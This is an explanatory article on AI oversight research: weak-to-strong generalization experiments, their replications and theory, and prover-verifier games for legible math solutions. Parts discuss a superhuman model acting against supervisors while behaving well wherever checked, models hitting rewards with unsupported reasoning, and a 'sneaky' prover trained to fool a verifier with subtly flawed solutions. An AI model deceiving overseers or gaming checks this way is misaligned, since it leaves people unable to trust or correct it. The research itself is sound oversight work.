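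Burns and colleagues give two figures for these tasks that seem to conflict. In their introduction, they say GPT-4 typically recovers about half of the gap when it learns from a model at roughly the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Later, they report a median PGR of about 25% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. They don't explain the difference. Both can be true if "about half" also covers supervisors somewhat larger than the smallest.

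The paper's best-known improvement, which raised PGR to nearly 80%, should be compared with the lower figure because both come from the widest gap. When Burns and colleagues presented the work in February 2024, Pavel Izmailov likewise described a rise from roughly 30% to almost 80%. In his example, the weak supervisor scored about 62% and GPT-4's ceiling was about 90%. On a task like that, a PGR of 25% means an accuracy of 69%, and a PGR of 80% means about 84%.

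The second setting was chess puzzles from the website Lichess, each with one best answer. The model read the moves of a game so far and had to write the best next move. PGR could exceed 40% when the supervisor and the student were fairly close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors. For any given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap, the opposite of the pattern on language tasks. If this also happened with human supervisors, the method would work less well as models became more capable relative to people.

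The third setting was reward modeling for ChatGPT, where the "correct" labels were human judgments about which of two replies was better. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was not much smaller. Burns and colleagues said they did not understand why the results were so much worse than on language tasks. Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that, on a later set of chat preferences, the best of four earlier methods recovered 23% of the gap after two researchers spent a week tuning. AI research agents then recovered 97%.

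The language models had probably seen questions like the test questions during pretraining, along with human answers, which might make their knowledge unusually easy to bring out. Burns and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment with newer vision models that had learned from images without labels, using AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, as the supervisor. AlexNet classified 56.6% of the test images correctly. The more accurate student reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of about 42%. Another student, with a lower ceiling, had a PGR of about 58%. Weak labels can therefore bring out abilities that a model did not get from human examples of the task, at least in image classification.

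### Letting the student disagree

In the basic method, training rewards the student for matching the supervisor, including where the supervisor is wrong. Burns and colleagues wanted the student to keep its own answer when it had good reason to disagree, so they added a term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂(x))

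Here f(x) is the student's probability that the answer to question x is yes, and f_w(x) is the weak supervisor's. f̂(x) is f(x) rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as its first input moves away from its second. The weight α sets how much the student's own prediction counts.

This is the same as training the student toward a blend of the two opinions:

target = (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂(x)

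If the student gives "yes" an 80% chance and the supervisor gives it 30%, the target under the basic method is 0.3, so training pushes the student toward "no". With α at 0.75, the value used for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, and the student's answer stays "yes".

At that setting, the target always favors the student's current answer, whatever the supervisor's label. The weak labels have the most influence early on, because α starts at 0 and rises to its full value over the first fifth of training. This lets the student learn from them what the task is before it begins reinforcing its own answers.

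The researchers set the rounding threshold so that exactly half of the answers in each batch counted as "yes", which matched their balanced collections of questions. This helps prevent the student from settling on the same answer for every question. It also makes the method hard to use outside tasks with a few possible answers in known proportions, and there is no obvious way to apply it to a task like writing an essay.

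On language tasks, this confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% when the gap between supervisor and student was widest. On many tasks, GPT-4 trained on the smallest supervisor's labels recovered almost its full performance. In its announcement, OpenAI compared the typical result to a model between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

The method did slightly worse than the basic one for smaller students, and it lowered performance on two or three of the 22 tasks. Those tended to be tasks where larger models did worse even with correct labels. The method did not help with reward modeling. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, later found only weak evidence of a benefit with much smaller open models, which fits the original results for models of that size.

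The confidence loss is also risky, because it works only if the student's disagreements with its supervisor are mostly right. On these tasks GPT-4 was far more accurate than its supervisor, so trusting it was reasonable. The same loss would strengthen a confident mistake or an unwanted preference in the student. During the February talk, an audience member questioned whether a method that encourages disagreement would preserve alignment. Burns replied that he expected people to be the supervisors, and that their labels would convey the desired task to a model that could do it better. He did not see the aim as passing alignment from one model to another.

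### Taking smaller steps

On chess puzzles, student models learned well from supervisors only somewhat smaller than themselves, so Burns and colleagues tried using a series of intermediate models when the size difference was large, a method alignment researchers call bootstrapping. They trained a slightly larger model on the smallest model's labels, had it label new puzzles to train a still larger model, and trained the final student on that larger model's labels. Leike had a similar process in mind for the automated alignment researcher.

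Bootstrapping clearly helped with chess, especially for the largest students. Accuracy leveled off as students grew under the basic method, but kept rising with two intermediate models. In preliminary tests, the improvement was small on language tasks, and there was none in reward modeling. The reward modeling result makes sense, because intermediate models help only if students learn better from supervisors closer to their own size, and in reward modeling students recovered little of the performance gap whatever the size difference.

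### Making the task familiar

For reward modeling, Burns and colleagues suspected that comparing two chatbot replies was not a very natural task for a base model, so they added a step called generative fine-tuning before training the student on the weak labels. In this step, the student learned to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, including the bad replies. This could make it more familiar with the material without showing it which replies people had preferred.

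The extra step also improved models trained on correct labels, so the researchers raised the ceiling to match. PGR still increased by about 10 to 20 percentage points. When they also stopped training at the best moment, PGR reached about 30 to 40%. They could find that moment only by checking the correct labels, so this result shows what might be possible and is not a usable method.

The student may also have had indirect help, because people or stronger models had written some of the replies it learned to predict, and these were better than its supervisor could produce. Burns and colleagues suggested repeating the experiment with replies from weaker models only.

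Most of the other methods the researchers tried did little or nothing. These included limiting how far training could change the student, averaging its parameters over the course of training, adding random noise to the labels, and rewarding the student for giving the same answer to a reworded question. Keeping only the labels the supervisor was most confident about helped when about 60% of the labels were correct, but not when 70 to 80% were. The researchers did not tune these methods carefully, so some might work better than they appeared to.

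### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

Izmailov pointed out that with unlimited data and perfect training, a student would not outperform the model it learns from. The student would reproduce every label exactly, including the mistakes, and the PGR would be zero. So the basic method relies on the student learning those labels imperfectly.

In the experiments, when the gap between supervisor and student was wide, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell, well before it had seen all the training examples once. Since it had not yet seen any example twice, it could not have been memorizing individual examples and was instead learning the patterns in the supervisor's mistakes.

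On language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 15 points compared with training to the end, and by about 10 points compared with stopping when the student best matched the weak labels. In reward modeling the gain was about 5 points. The confidence loss made training too long less harmful on language tasks. People supervising a superhuman system would have no correct labels to use in deciding when to stop. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also gives a theoretical argument against "excessive training" on weak labels.

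Burns and colleagues also measured how often the student and supervisor gave the same answer. A student that got every yes-or-no question right would agree with a 60% accurate supervisor 60% of the time. In practice, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the students must have copied some mistakes. The confidence loss lowered agreement, mainly on questions the supervisor had got wrong.

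Larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. This surprised the researchers, because a larger model has more capacity to fit any set of labels and training rewarded it for doing so. The result is encouraging but may not apply to a superhuman system, which would have learned from a lot of human writing and could be very good at predicting what a person would say.

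To see how much this might matter, the researchers made copying easy by adding a sentence to each question that gave the supervisor's opinion that the answer was correct or incorrect, then asking what the student thought. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with the basic method, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The labels were as accurate as before, but the student could now predict them more easily from the supervisor's stated opinion than by doing the task.

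Random mistakes, by contrast, can leave the student more accurate than its labels. Suppose 60% of the labels are correct and the rest are wrong at random. The student cannot predict which labels are wrong, so its best strategy is to give the true answer a 60% chance. Choosing the more likely answer then gets every question right. When Burns and colleagues flipped correct labels at random, students did much better than their labels, but they did barely better when the supervisor's mistakes were easy to reproduce. The accuracy of human labels is therefore a poor guide to how well this would work with people, because the result also depends on whether their mistakes follow a pattern the model can learn.

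People are likely to label easy cases correctly and hard ones badly. The researchers tested a version of this by training models on correct answers to easy chess puzzles only. The models improved on somewhat harder puzzles, but on the hardest ones they did about the same as models with no puzzle training, or slightly worse. In the language experiments, large models trained on easy questions often did well on harder ones.

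### How much did the student already know?

Burns and colleagues thought weak labels would work best when the student already represented the task clearly inside itself, which they called salience. One sign of salience is that the student can do the task when prompted. On seven of the language tasks, they gave models a short instruction, with or without five worked examples. Most models did poorly, but on many tasks the largest did about as well as after fine-tuning on correct labels.

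This makes the largest students' positive PGRs less impressive. PGR compares a student with its supervisor, but not with how the student could have done without the supervisor's labels. In chess, some students that learned from very weak supervisors played worse than the same models with no puzzle training. When Burns presented the results in December 2023, an audience member asked whether it would be better to ignore the weak labels. Burns answered that simply prompting the model was competitive at the size of GPT-4 but did much worse for smaller models. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss still generally beat prompting with examples.

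Another test of salience looked inside the student. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity and computes a weighted sum. If a probe can find the right answer, the model already represents it in a form that is easy to read off. On a selection of the language tasks, they compared three ways of using correct labels:

- A probe on the original model averaged 72% accuracy.
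- A probe on a model that had first been fine-tuned on weak labels averaged 78%.
- Fine-tuning the whole model averaged 82%.

Fine-tuning on weak labels thus closed 6 points of the 10-point gap between the original probe and full fine-tuning. After that training, the student's own answers were noticeably less accurate than the probe's. Flawed labels had made the right answer easier to find inside the model, even though the model often didn't give it. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) later examined in theory how training on weak labels brings out such features.

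The probe needs correct labels, so it is useful for studying the student but is not a solution. Burns and colleagues suggested using weak labels twice, first to make the concept easier to read and then to train a simple probe, which might be less able to copy the supervisor's mistakes.

### A proof of concept

Burns and colleagues called their methods proofs of concept and did not recommend deploying them. None worked in every setting. They were encouraged that students consistently outperformed their supervisors and that simple changes could make a large difference. They hoped better versions would eventually let people train reliable reward models or safety classifiers for systems they could not evaluate themselves.

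Leike, a coauthor, explained in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* how this might fit into the larger plan. For example, people could compare answers with the help of AI critics, and a strong model could then learn a reward model from their imperfect choices. He estimated very roughly that the first systems the team wanted to align would use up to four orders of magnitude more pretraining compute than human-level systems, while the widest gap in the experiment was about seven orders of magnitude.

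But Leike was still uneasy about relying on generalization where nobody could check the result, which he called a "leap of faith". A superhuman model could probably detect when people were doing this, and that would be a natural time for it to act against them. He preferred to use the method as a check on systems trained with assisted evaluation. The plan also assumed that base models would not already be deceptive or have long-term goals of their own.

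Burns and colleagues also concluded that their results were evidence that RLHF without further work "will likely scale poorly" to superhuman models. They changed "will likely" to "may" in the version they published at a machine learning conference in 2024. The softer wording fits the evidence better. Reward models trained on weak labels recovered little of the gap, which is a bad sign for a method that depends on reward models. But the labels came from small models, whose mistakes may differ from people's. The researchers also measured only how well the reward models predicted preferences and did not use them to train a chatbot, so they could not tell how much harm the errors would do.

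## Did weak-to-strong generalization hold up?

Student models usually beat their weak supervisors. Researchers outside OpenAI have reproduced this effect with open models, and theorists have worked out several conditions under which it should occur. The implications for people supervising a superhuman system are much less clear, because later experiments have mostly kept using small models in place of people, on tasks whose answers people already know.

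### Two reasons the results may be too optimistic

Burns and colleagues pointed out two differences between their experiment and the problem they cared about, and thought that either could have inflated their results.

One difference between the experiments and humans supervising a superhuman model is how easily the student can imitate its supervisor. A superhuman model that had read a lot of human writing could be good at predicting people's mistakes, whereas GPT-4 had no comparable practice at predicting a small language model's. Training on flawed labels favors imitation whenever the student is capable of it.

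Burns and colleagues had already seen PGR fall almost to zero when each question stated the supervisor's opinion. They also tried labels with the usual number of mistakes, all on the longest questions. Students learned this pattern much faster than they learned a small model's real mistakes. The pattern is plausible, since people may well make more mistakes on long and complicated cases.

The other difference is that GPT-4 had probably seen human answers to questions like the ones in the tests, so the weak labels may only have had to bring out something it had read. There would be no examples of people correctly judging whether a new kind of program is safe, so a superhuman model's knowledge of this would have to come from somewhere else. Burns and colleagues suspected that such knowledge would be harder to bring out.

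The AlexNet experiment avoided this problem because its students were pretrained with DINO, a method that needs no labels. The students still recovered around half of the gap.

That is good evidence on one of the two worries but not on imitation, because the researchers trained only a linear classifier on top of each vision model, which left limited room to copy AlexNet's mistakes. Naming objects in photographs is also easy for people. Burns and colleagues suggested checking more directly by having third-graders supervise the strongest available models and seeing whether the results looked similar.

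### Replications on open models

EleutherAI had a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters supervise Llama 3, which had 8 billion, on 25 sets of questions, most of them from OpenAI's experiment. Llama 3 beat its supervisor on 21 sets, and all the models were nearly perfect on the other four. The effect therefore doesn't depend on the models sharing an architecture and pretraining data, as OpenAI's did, since Qwen and Llama come from different companies.

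Using different model families for the supervisor and student may even help. *CritICL* (2026) found that models within a family tend to fail in similar ways, and a student is unlikely to correct a mistake it would have made itself. People's mistakes may differ more from a model's, which would make them easier for the model to correct, unless it has also learned to predict those mistakes.

EleutherAI had little success improving on the basic method. In one attempt, the student relabeled its own training data and a fresh copy learned from the new labels, but two rounds of this brought no consistent gain. Removing the labels that differed most from a simple probe's predictions generally made results worse. EleutherAI suggested that ordinary training on weak labels might already draw out nearly all of the student's knowledge about these tasks.

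The student's knowledge depends on its pretraining. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced this in detail using Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models with published snapshots from different points in pretraining. A model with about 1 billion parameters supervised 154 snapshots of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and 317 of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. The task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was more helpful or less harmful.

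The earliest snapshots, including roughly the first 15 from Pythia, did not beat their supervisor. Later ones did, and their performance improved for a while before leveling off. The researchers also measured how accurately a linear probe could read the right answer from each snapshot's internal activity. In one setting, that accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in how well the snapshots later learned from weak labels.

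These results support OpenAI's explanation that weak labels bring out knowledge the student already has. They also strengthen the worry about pretraining. If the method works only for concepts that pretraining has made easy to read, it may not work for the superhuman judgments developers most want to bring out.

### When should a student beat its teacher?

EleutherAI described the effect in terms of evidence and prior belief. The weak labels fit the supervisor's flawed rule better than the correct one, but pretraining makes the correct rule much more plausible to the student before it sees the labels. Theorists have since proved more precise versions of this idea.

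Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, showed that under certain conditions the student improves on its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement

The teacher's error and the student's error are each an average squared difference from the truth, and the disagreement between teacher and student is the average squared difference between them. If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the trained student still differs from the teacher by 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.12.

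The proof is geometric. Every function the student could learn can be pictured as a point on a flat sheet, with the truth also on the sheet and the teacher above it. Training moves the student to the point on the sheet closest to the teacher, which is directly below it. Teacher, student and truth then form a right triangle. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from teacher to truth is the sum of the squared distances from teacher to student and from student to truth. The student's error is therefore smaller than the teacher's, because it leaves out the part that the student could not reproduce.

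The central condition is that the student's internal features must be good enough that a simple function of them gives the right answers. The set of functions must also be convex, meaning that it contains every blend of any two of its functions. The set is convex when developers train only a model's last layer, but usually not when they train the whole network. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result from numerical predictions to classification.

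The theorem also makes the worry about imitation precise. If the teacher is also on the sheet, the student can match it exactly, which leaves no disagreement between them and therefore no guaranteed gain. A superhuman model that could predict its human supervisors perfectly would be in this position.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derived a limit on the gain as well:

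|student's error − teacher's error| ≤ C × √disagreement

Here C is a constant, and the errors and the disagreement are KL divergences, which measure how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another. The main condition is that the models never give any answer a probability of zero. A student that hardly disagrees with its teacher can be only slightly better than it. Training on the teacher's labels works by reducing that disagreement, which helps explain why training for too long does harm. Under the same bound, the student could also be worse than its teacher by the same amount, so disagreement makes a gain possible but does not guarantee one.

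Whether the student is likely to be right when it disagrees with the teacher depends on where the teacher's mistakes fall. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, considered a teacher that labels movie reviews by a crude rule. It labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and gives no label if they appear equally often.

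Their central condition, called expansion, is roughly that mislabeled examples have many correctly labeled neighbors, such as paraphrases that happen to use the right word. The student must also usually give neighboring examples the same answer. It then cannot copy a mistake without also getting some of the correctly labeled neighbors wrong, which training penalizes. Their bound for the labeled examples is:

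student's error ≤ disagreement + α(1 − 3c/2) + 2αρ/(1 − 2α)

Suppose the teacher is wrong on 20% of examples (α) and the student disagrees with it on 10%. Suppose also that c, which measures how strong the expansion is, is 0.6, and that the student's answer changes for at least some neighbors on 3% of examples (ρ). The student's error is then at most 10 + 2 + 2 = 14%.

Lang and colleagues tested this with a linear classifier on top of a pretrained language model. Among the negative reviews that the rule had labeled, the rule was wrong on 11% and the student on 4%. Among the positive ones, the rule was wrong on 33% and the student on 35%. Their estimated bounds on the student's error rate were 5% and 37%, so the theory correctly predicted an improvement only on the negative reviews. The student also did much better than chance on reviews the rule had left unlabeled, with error rates of 16%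 on negative reviews and 29% on positive ones.

A student model that only counted words could have reproduced the rule perfectly by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", and it would have learned nothing else. The pretrained student's features made the rule harder to copy this way.

Expansion is a reasonable assumption when supervisors make scattered mistakes, but it fails when they misjudge a whole category of cases, because the mislabeled examples then have no correctly labeled neighbors. The theory therefore helps least with the errors that developers of superhuman systems have most reason to worry about, such as reviewers missing every instance of a type of security flaw that none of them knows about.

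Theorists still disagree about what a student needs to improve on its teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three earlier explanations: the student has more capacity, developers restrain its training more heavily, or they stop it early. The paper then considers a student with none of these advantages. In the simplest case, the student sees too few labeled examples to reproduce the teacher exactly.

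*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies simple two-layer networks in which the student is wider than the teacher. In the best case, the student's error is proportional to the square of the teacher's, so halving the teacher's error would cut the student's to a quarter. These networks have no pretraining like a language model's, so weak-to-strong generalization doesn't always require it, though it seems to matter a great deal for language models. In each of the explanations, something prevents the student from copying its teacher completely.

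### Learning from the cases people get right

Developers could also train a model only on easy cases, which people are likely to judge well, and hope that it extends what it learns to harder ones. This is called easy-to-hard generalization. When OpenAI tested this with chess puzzles, models trained on puzzles with difficulty ratings below 900 or 1200 often improved on those rated up to about 1500, but not on those rated above 2000.

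In the language experiments, large models often did well without hard training questions, but including them generally raised accuracy. Every label was correct, so the lack of hard examples is a problem even without labeling errors.

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) had more success by selecting the weak labels most likely to be right. They trained a small network to predict from the weak teacher's internal activity whether its answer was correct. The network learned from one set of labeled questions, then scored the teacher's answers to other sets, and the student trained only on the highest-scoring answers. On general-knowledge questions, 98% of the selected answers were correct. The selection also favored easier questions.

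The table shows average accuracy on general-knowledge questions for the largest student in each of two model families.

| | OLMo 2, 13B | Qwen3, 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 43.1% | 52.6% |
| Student before training | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Student trained on unselected weak labels | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Student trained on selected weak labels | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |

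Across eight student models, selected weak labels worked about as well as correct labels in five cases, better in one and worse in two. EleutherAI had guessed that ordinary training brings out nearly everything, leaving little for better methods to add. These results make that guess look too pessimistic, at least for some models.

The figures for OLMo also show how far PGR can overstate what weak labels add. By OpenAI's formula, the student has a PGR of 83% after training on unselected weak labels, but it already has a PGR of 81% before any training. Correct labels added 7.4 points to its accuracy, while unselected weak labels added only 0.9, or about 12% as much. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measured recovery from the untrained student's accuracy instead. The problem was probably smaller in OpenAI's experiments, where the weak supervisors had themselves been trained and prompting alone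 worked badly for all but the largest students.

Selection also worked on competition mathematics. A teacher that solved only about 4% of the test problems helped raise an 8-billion-parameter student's score from 18.9% to 26.6%. Training on correct labels raised it to 27.4%. This result is encouraging for easy-to-hard generalization, but the method needs some correct labels for a similar task, and it worked less well when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. Developers also can't read the internal activity of human supervisors, so they would need another way to tell which human judgments to trust.

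### Objections to the experiment

These experiments checked only whether answers were correct, so a high score does not show that a student is honest. Burns and colleagues defined honesty as a model reporting what it believes, whether or not the belief is true, and listed it among the things they hoped to bring out of a superhuman model. A student that reports its beliefs and one that predicts what a well-informed person would say can get the same score on science questions. Their answers differ when a student knows something no person does, and researchers cannot grade those cases.

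OpenAI replied in part that the setup works for any task, so researchers can make the tests more realistic over time. The plan also assumed that a superhuman model would have a concept such as honesty and apply it to new cases as people would want. Success at classifying tweets is weak evidence for that assumption, though it may be true. EleutherAI concluded that even when a model generalizes as intended, developers need a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision to confirm it.

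A more serious objection, which critics had already raised against the 2022 plan, is that a model working against its supervisors could behave well wherever they could check. A high PGR would then not be reassuring. Burns and colleagues avoided this objection by assuming that base models would have no long-term goals. They wanted to elicit such a model's knowledge and then use it to build an aligned agent.

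This order makes sense as long as the important knowledge is already in the base model. But Burns and colleagues thought that future models might acquire superhuman abilities through reinforcement learning, which trains a model to achieve goals. The more this happens, the less developers can rely on starting with a capable model that has no goals.

OpenAI did not use its weakly supervised reward models to train a chatbot, so it is also uncertain whether a good result would hold up under such training. The training could lead the chatbot to give replies unlike any in the reward model's training data. The plan assumed either that a little optimization would suffice or that developers could make the reward model robust enough.

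Le and colleagues trained weakly supervised reward models on one collection of human preferences and tested them on others. A Qwen student trained on one set of harmlessness judgments beat its teacher by 1.48 percentage points on similar data, but by only 0.52 points on a different set. A student trained with the confidence loss did very well on familiar data but slightly worse than its teacher on another collection.

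Le and colleagues improved the results by penalizing the student when its internal activity drifted too far from that of the original pretrained model. In one case, this raised the student's advantage on unfamiliar data from 0.60 to 4.41 points, but in another the student remained 2.61 points worse than its teacher. They did not train chatbots against these reward models, so the results could be worse under strong optimization.

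The evidence from reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks is mixed. In Uzunoğlu and colleagues' mathematics experiment, which used reinforcement learning, the 8-billion-parameter student reached 26.0% even with unselected weak answers. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that success with scarce data or noisy rewards depended largely on the model's state before reinforcement learning began. Some models quickly reached their maximum reward by giving correct answers with reasoning that did not support them. Their outputs stayed varied, which researchers normally take as a healthy sign. More reinforcement learning was unlikely to help these models, but fine-tuning them on explicit reasoning beforehand did help.

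### How researchers use the method now

The term "weak-to-strong" now covers much work that has little to do with people supervising superhuman systems. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) uses a small model to guide the training of a larger one on reasoning problems. The method measures how training changed the small model, then strengthens the parts of the larger model's updates that point in the same direction. A verifier supplies the reward, so the larger model doesn't have to overcome bad labels. The method also works when the larger model guides the smaller one, so it is more a general training technique than a test of weak supervision.

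*Allspark* (2026) describes several related methods, some of which leave the large model unchanged and steer its output using the difference between a small model before and after training. *DC-W2S* (2026) is closer to the original problem. It selects useful examples from unreliable labels to train a model that judges individual steps of biological reasoning, where good labels are hard to get.

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) combines generalization with assisted evaluation, as Leike had suggested. The weak model writes a critique instead of a label or a grade, because it may be able to say something useful about an answer it could not judge as a whole. A strong model sees the critique and answers, and a copy of the strong model then learns to give equally good answers without it. The method assumes the critiques are not misleading, and misleading critiques were already a problem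 for CriticGPT.

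## Can models be trained to write solutions people can check?

A critique model helps people check an existing answer. OpenAI also tried training a model to write answers that are easier to check. The Games team within Superalignment did this work, and OpenAI published it in July 2024, two months after breaking up the larger team. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines legibility as how reliably people can tell whether a written solution is correct by reading it. The training preserved legibility while making the model better at math, but the model solved fewer problems than one trained only to get the right answer.

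### Right answers, unreadable solutions

The researchers used grade-school word problems, such as working out a father's age from a few clues about his family. Language models usually solve these by writing out their steps, called a chain of thought, before giving the answer. The researchers started with a model from the GPT-4 family that had been lightly fine-tuned on mathematical text, including derivations written by people. They then trained it with reinforcement learning. A program compared the model's final answer with the known one, and the reward depended only on that comparison, not on the steps.

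The model became much more accurate. It also began to solve each problem in several ways, which made its solutions longer. Late in training, the solutions were mostly unintelligible even when the answer was right. Accuracy eventually dropped sharply because the solutions were reaching the maximum length.

To measure legibility, the researchers gave contractors 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was valid, without a calculator or scratch paper. Contractors could reliably tell the starting model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. With the trained model's solutions, they were slower and made nearly twice as many errors, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). Their accuracy fell most on problems the model often got wrong, where a reader's check is most useful. Some of the drop in accuracy may be due to length, since a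 reader may not finish a long solution in 45 seconds.

### The training game

The remedy builds on *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a University of Toronto paper that describes a game between two neural networks. Training rewards the verifier, a limited but trusted network, for answering a yes-or-no question correctly. It rewards the more capable prover for getting the verifier to answer "yes", whether or not that is correct. The two therefore cooperate when the correct answer is "yes" and compete when it is "no".

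In one experiment, the verifier had to decide whether a small picture made of red and blue squares contained a blue plus sign. It could look at only part of the picture, so it depended on the prover to tell it where to look. The prover learned to send the location of the blue plus if there was one, and otherwise the location of whatever looked most like one. The verifier learned to check the spot and reject the lookalikes. Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and kept training the prover to fool it, but the prover failed. A verifier that had trained with an always-cooperative prover accepted every false claim under the same test.

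The order of play mattered. If the prover commits to a strategy first, its best choice is to send messages that reveal nothing, because the verifier would use any information to answer "no" when that is correct. If the verifier commits first, it needs a rule that works even against the most persuasive prover, which favors rules that check the evidence.

A math problem has many possible answers, so Kirchner and colleagues replaced the prover that always argues for "yes" with a single model that plays two roles. In the helpful role, the model should write correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it should write incorrect ones that convince the verifier, and its prompt asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Each round of training went like this:

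1. The verifier trains on correct and incorrect solutions and learns to give the correct ones higher scores.
2. The prover trains against that verifier, with each problem randomly assigned to the helpful or the sneaky role.
3. The researchers add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data, so a trick that worked in this round is less likely to work in the next.

Both models restart from their original state in every round, and only the verifier's training data changes. The prover and verifier also train on separate sets of problems.

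The prover's reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. A solution with an above-average score earns the difference if its correctness fits the role, and loses the difference if it doesn't. Any other solution gets −1. Suppose the model writes four solutions with an average score of 0.5:

| Solution | Verifier's score | Correct? | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
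|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | No | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| B | 1 | Yes | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| C | 0 | Yes | −1 | −1 |
| D | −1 | No | −1 | −1 |

Solution C is correct but unconvincing, so the helpful prover loses a point for it. The game therefore trains the prover to write solutions that are legible as well as correct.

### Completeness and soundness

Kirchner and colleagues defined success by two conditions, which they adapted from the theory of interactive proofs in computer science:

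- **Completeness:** For every problem, the helpful prover writes a correct solution and the verifier accepts it.
- **Soundness:** The verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind as the helpful one could write.

Both conditions are necessary, because a verifier could accept every correct solution by accepting all solutions, including incorrect ones, and it could be sound but useless if it rejected everything.

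According to the paper's Theorem 1, a verifier and a helpful prover form part of a Stackelberg equilibrium if and only if they are complete and sound. In such an equilibrium, the verifier commits to a strategy, the prover gives its best response, and neither could do better by changing. If the verifier would give some incorrect solution a positive score, for example, the sneaky prover could gain by switching to that solution, so the game would not be in equilibrium.

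The theorem assumes that a prover can be any function from problems to solutions, which is not true of any real language model. It also assumes that any solution that fits the prover's role gets a higher reward than any that doesn't, and that among those that fit, more convincing solutions get higher rewards. The proof also requires that the verifier can reach zero error, which is doubtful for a model chosen because it is small. The theorem describes the equilibrium but does not show that training will reach it. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledged that their experiments did not match the theory exactly and that they had no guarantee of finding an equilibrium efficiently.

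The theory was of limited help in choosing a reward. The researchers tried one that followed the theory's assumptions more closely, giving a solution its full score if it fit the prover's role and a fixed penalty otherwise, but it worked worse than the reward they preferred. The helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed different styles, which a very small classifier could tell apart throughout training. The researchers suspected that the verifier was learning to recognize the style instead of checking the math. With their preferred reward, the same kind of classifier did little better than chance by the last round.

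### What the training achieved

The verifiers became harder to fool. In each round the sneaky prover eventually found incorrect solutions that scored as well as correct ones, but this generally took more training in later rounds. To rule out a side effect of using one model as both the helpful and the sneaky prover, the researchers trained three separate sneaky provers, each with a different reward. Once a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute had completed its first round of training, none of the three could beat it within 8,000 steps. Two of them could still beat the smaller verifier used in the main experiment until the fifth round. A stronger attacker might have beaten both verifiers.

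The helpful prover solved more problems as the rounds went on, and people judged its solutions more accurately and more quickly. These results come from the main human study, in which 75 contractors made nearly 16,000 judgments on a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions. By the end, the helpful prover was about as legible as the starting model and considerably more accurate. The improved legibility in the paper's title is relative to the early rounds and to training for correctness alone, not to the starting model.

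Kirchner and colleagues had not expected a small model to substitute so well for human readers. They didn't train the prover on people's judgments of clarity, yet solutions that were easier for the verifier to check were also easier for people to check. This is the paper's most useful finding, because people can't read and grade enough solutions to train a model this way.

OpenAI said the method achieved half of the performance gain that came from training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put final accuracy at about 60% with the method and 80% without it. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss of accuracy a legibility tax and thought they might have overestimated it. One reason was that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when its solutions were less accurate but easier to read, though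 they knew of no principled way to choose when to stop.

### Choosing the verifier

The game worked similarly with verifiers that had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. In one solution to the problem about the father's age, the prover repeatedly wrote that it would introduce "useful concepts", then began calculating in dollars. A verifier this weak may be unable to check even a clear solution.

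Training also failed when the verifier was as large as the prover. The prover solved problems well but wrote poor explanations, and the verifier did not become harder to fool from round to round. The researchers suggested that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. They also cautioned that they had not tuned their settings for each size, so better settings might make training work in some of these cases.

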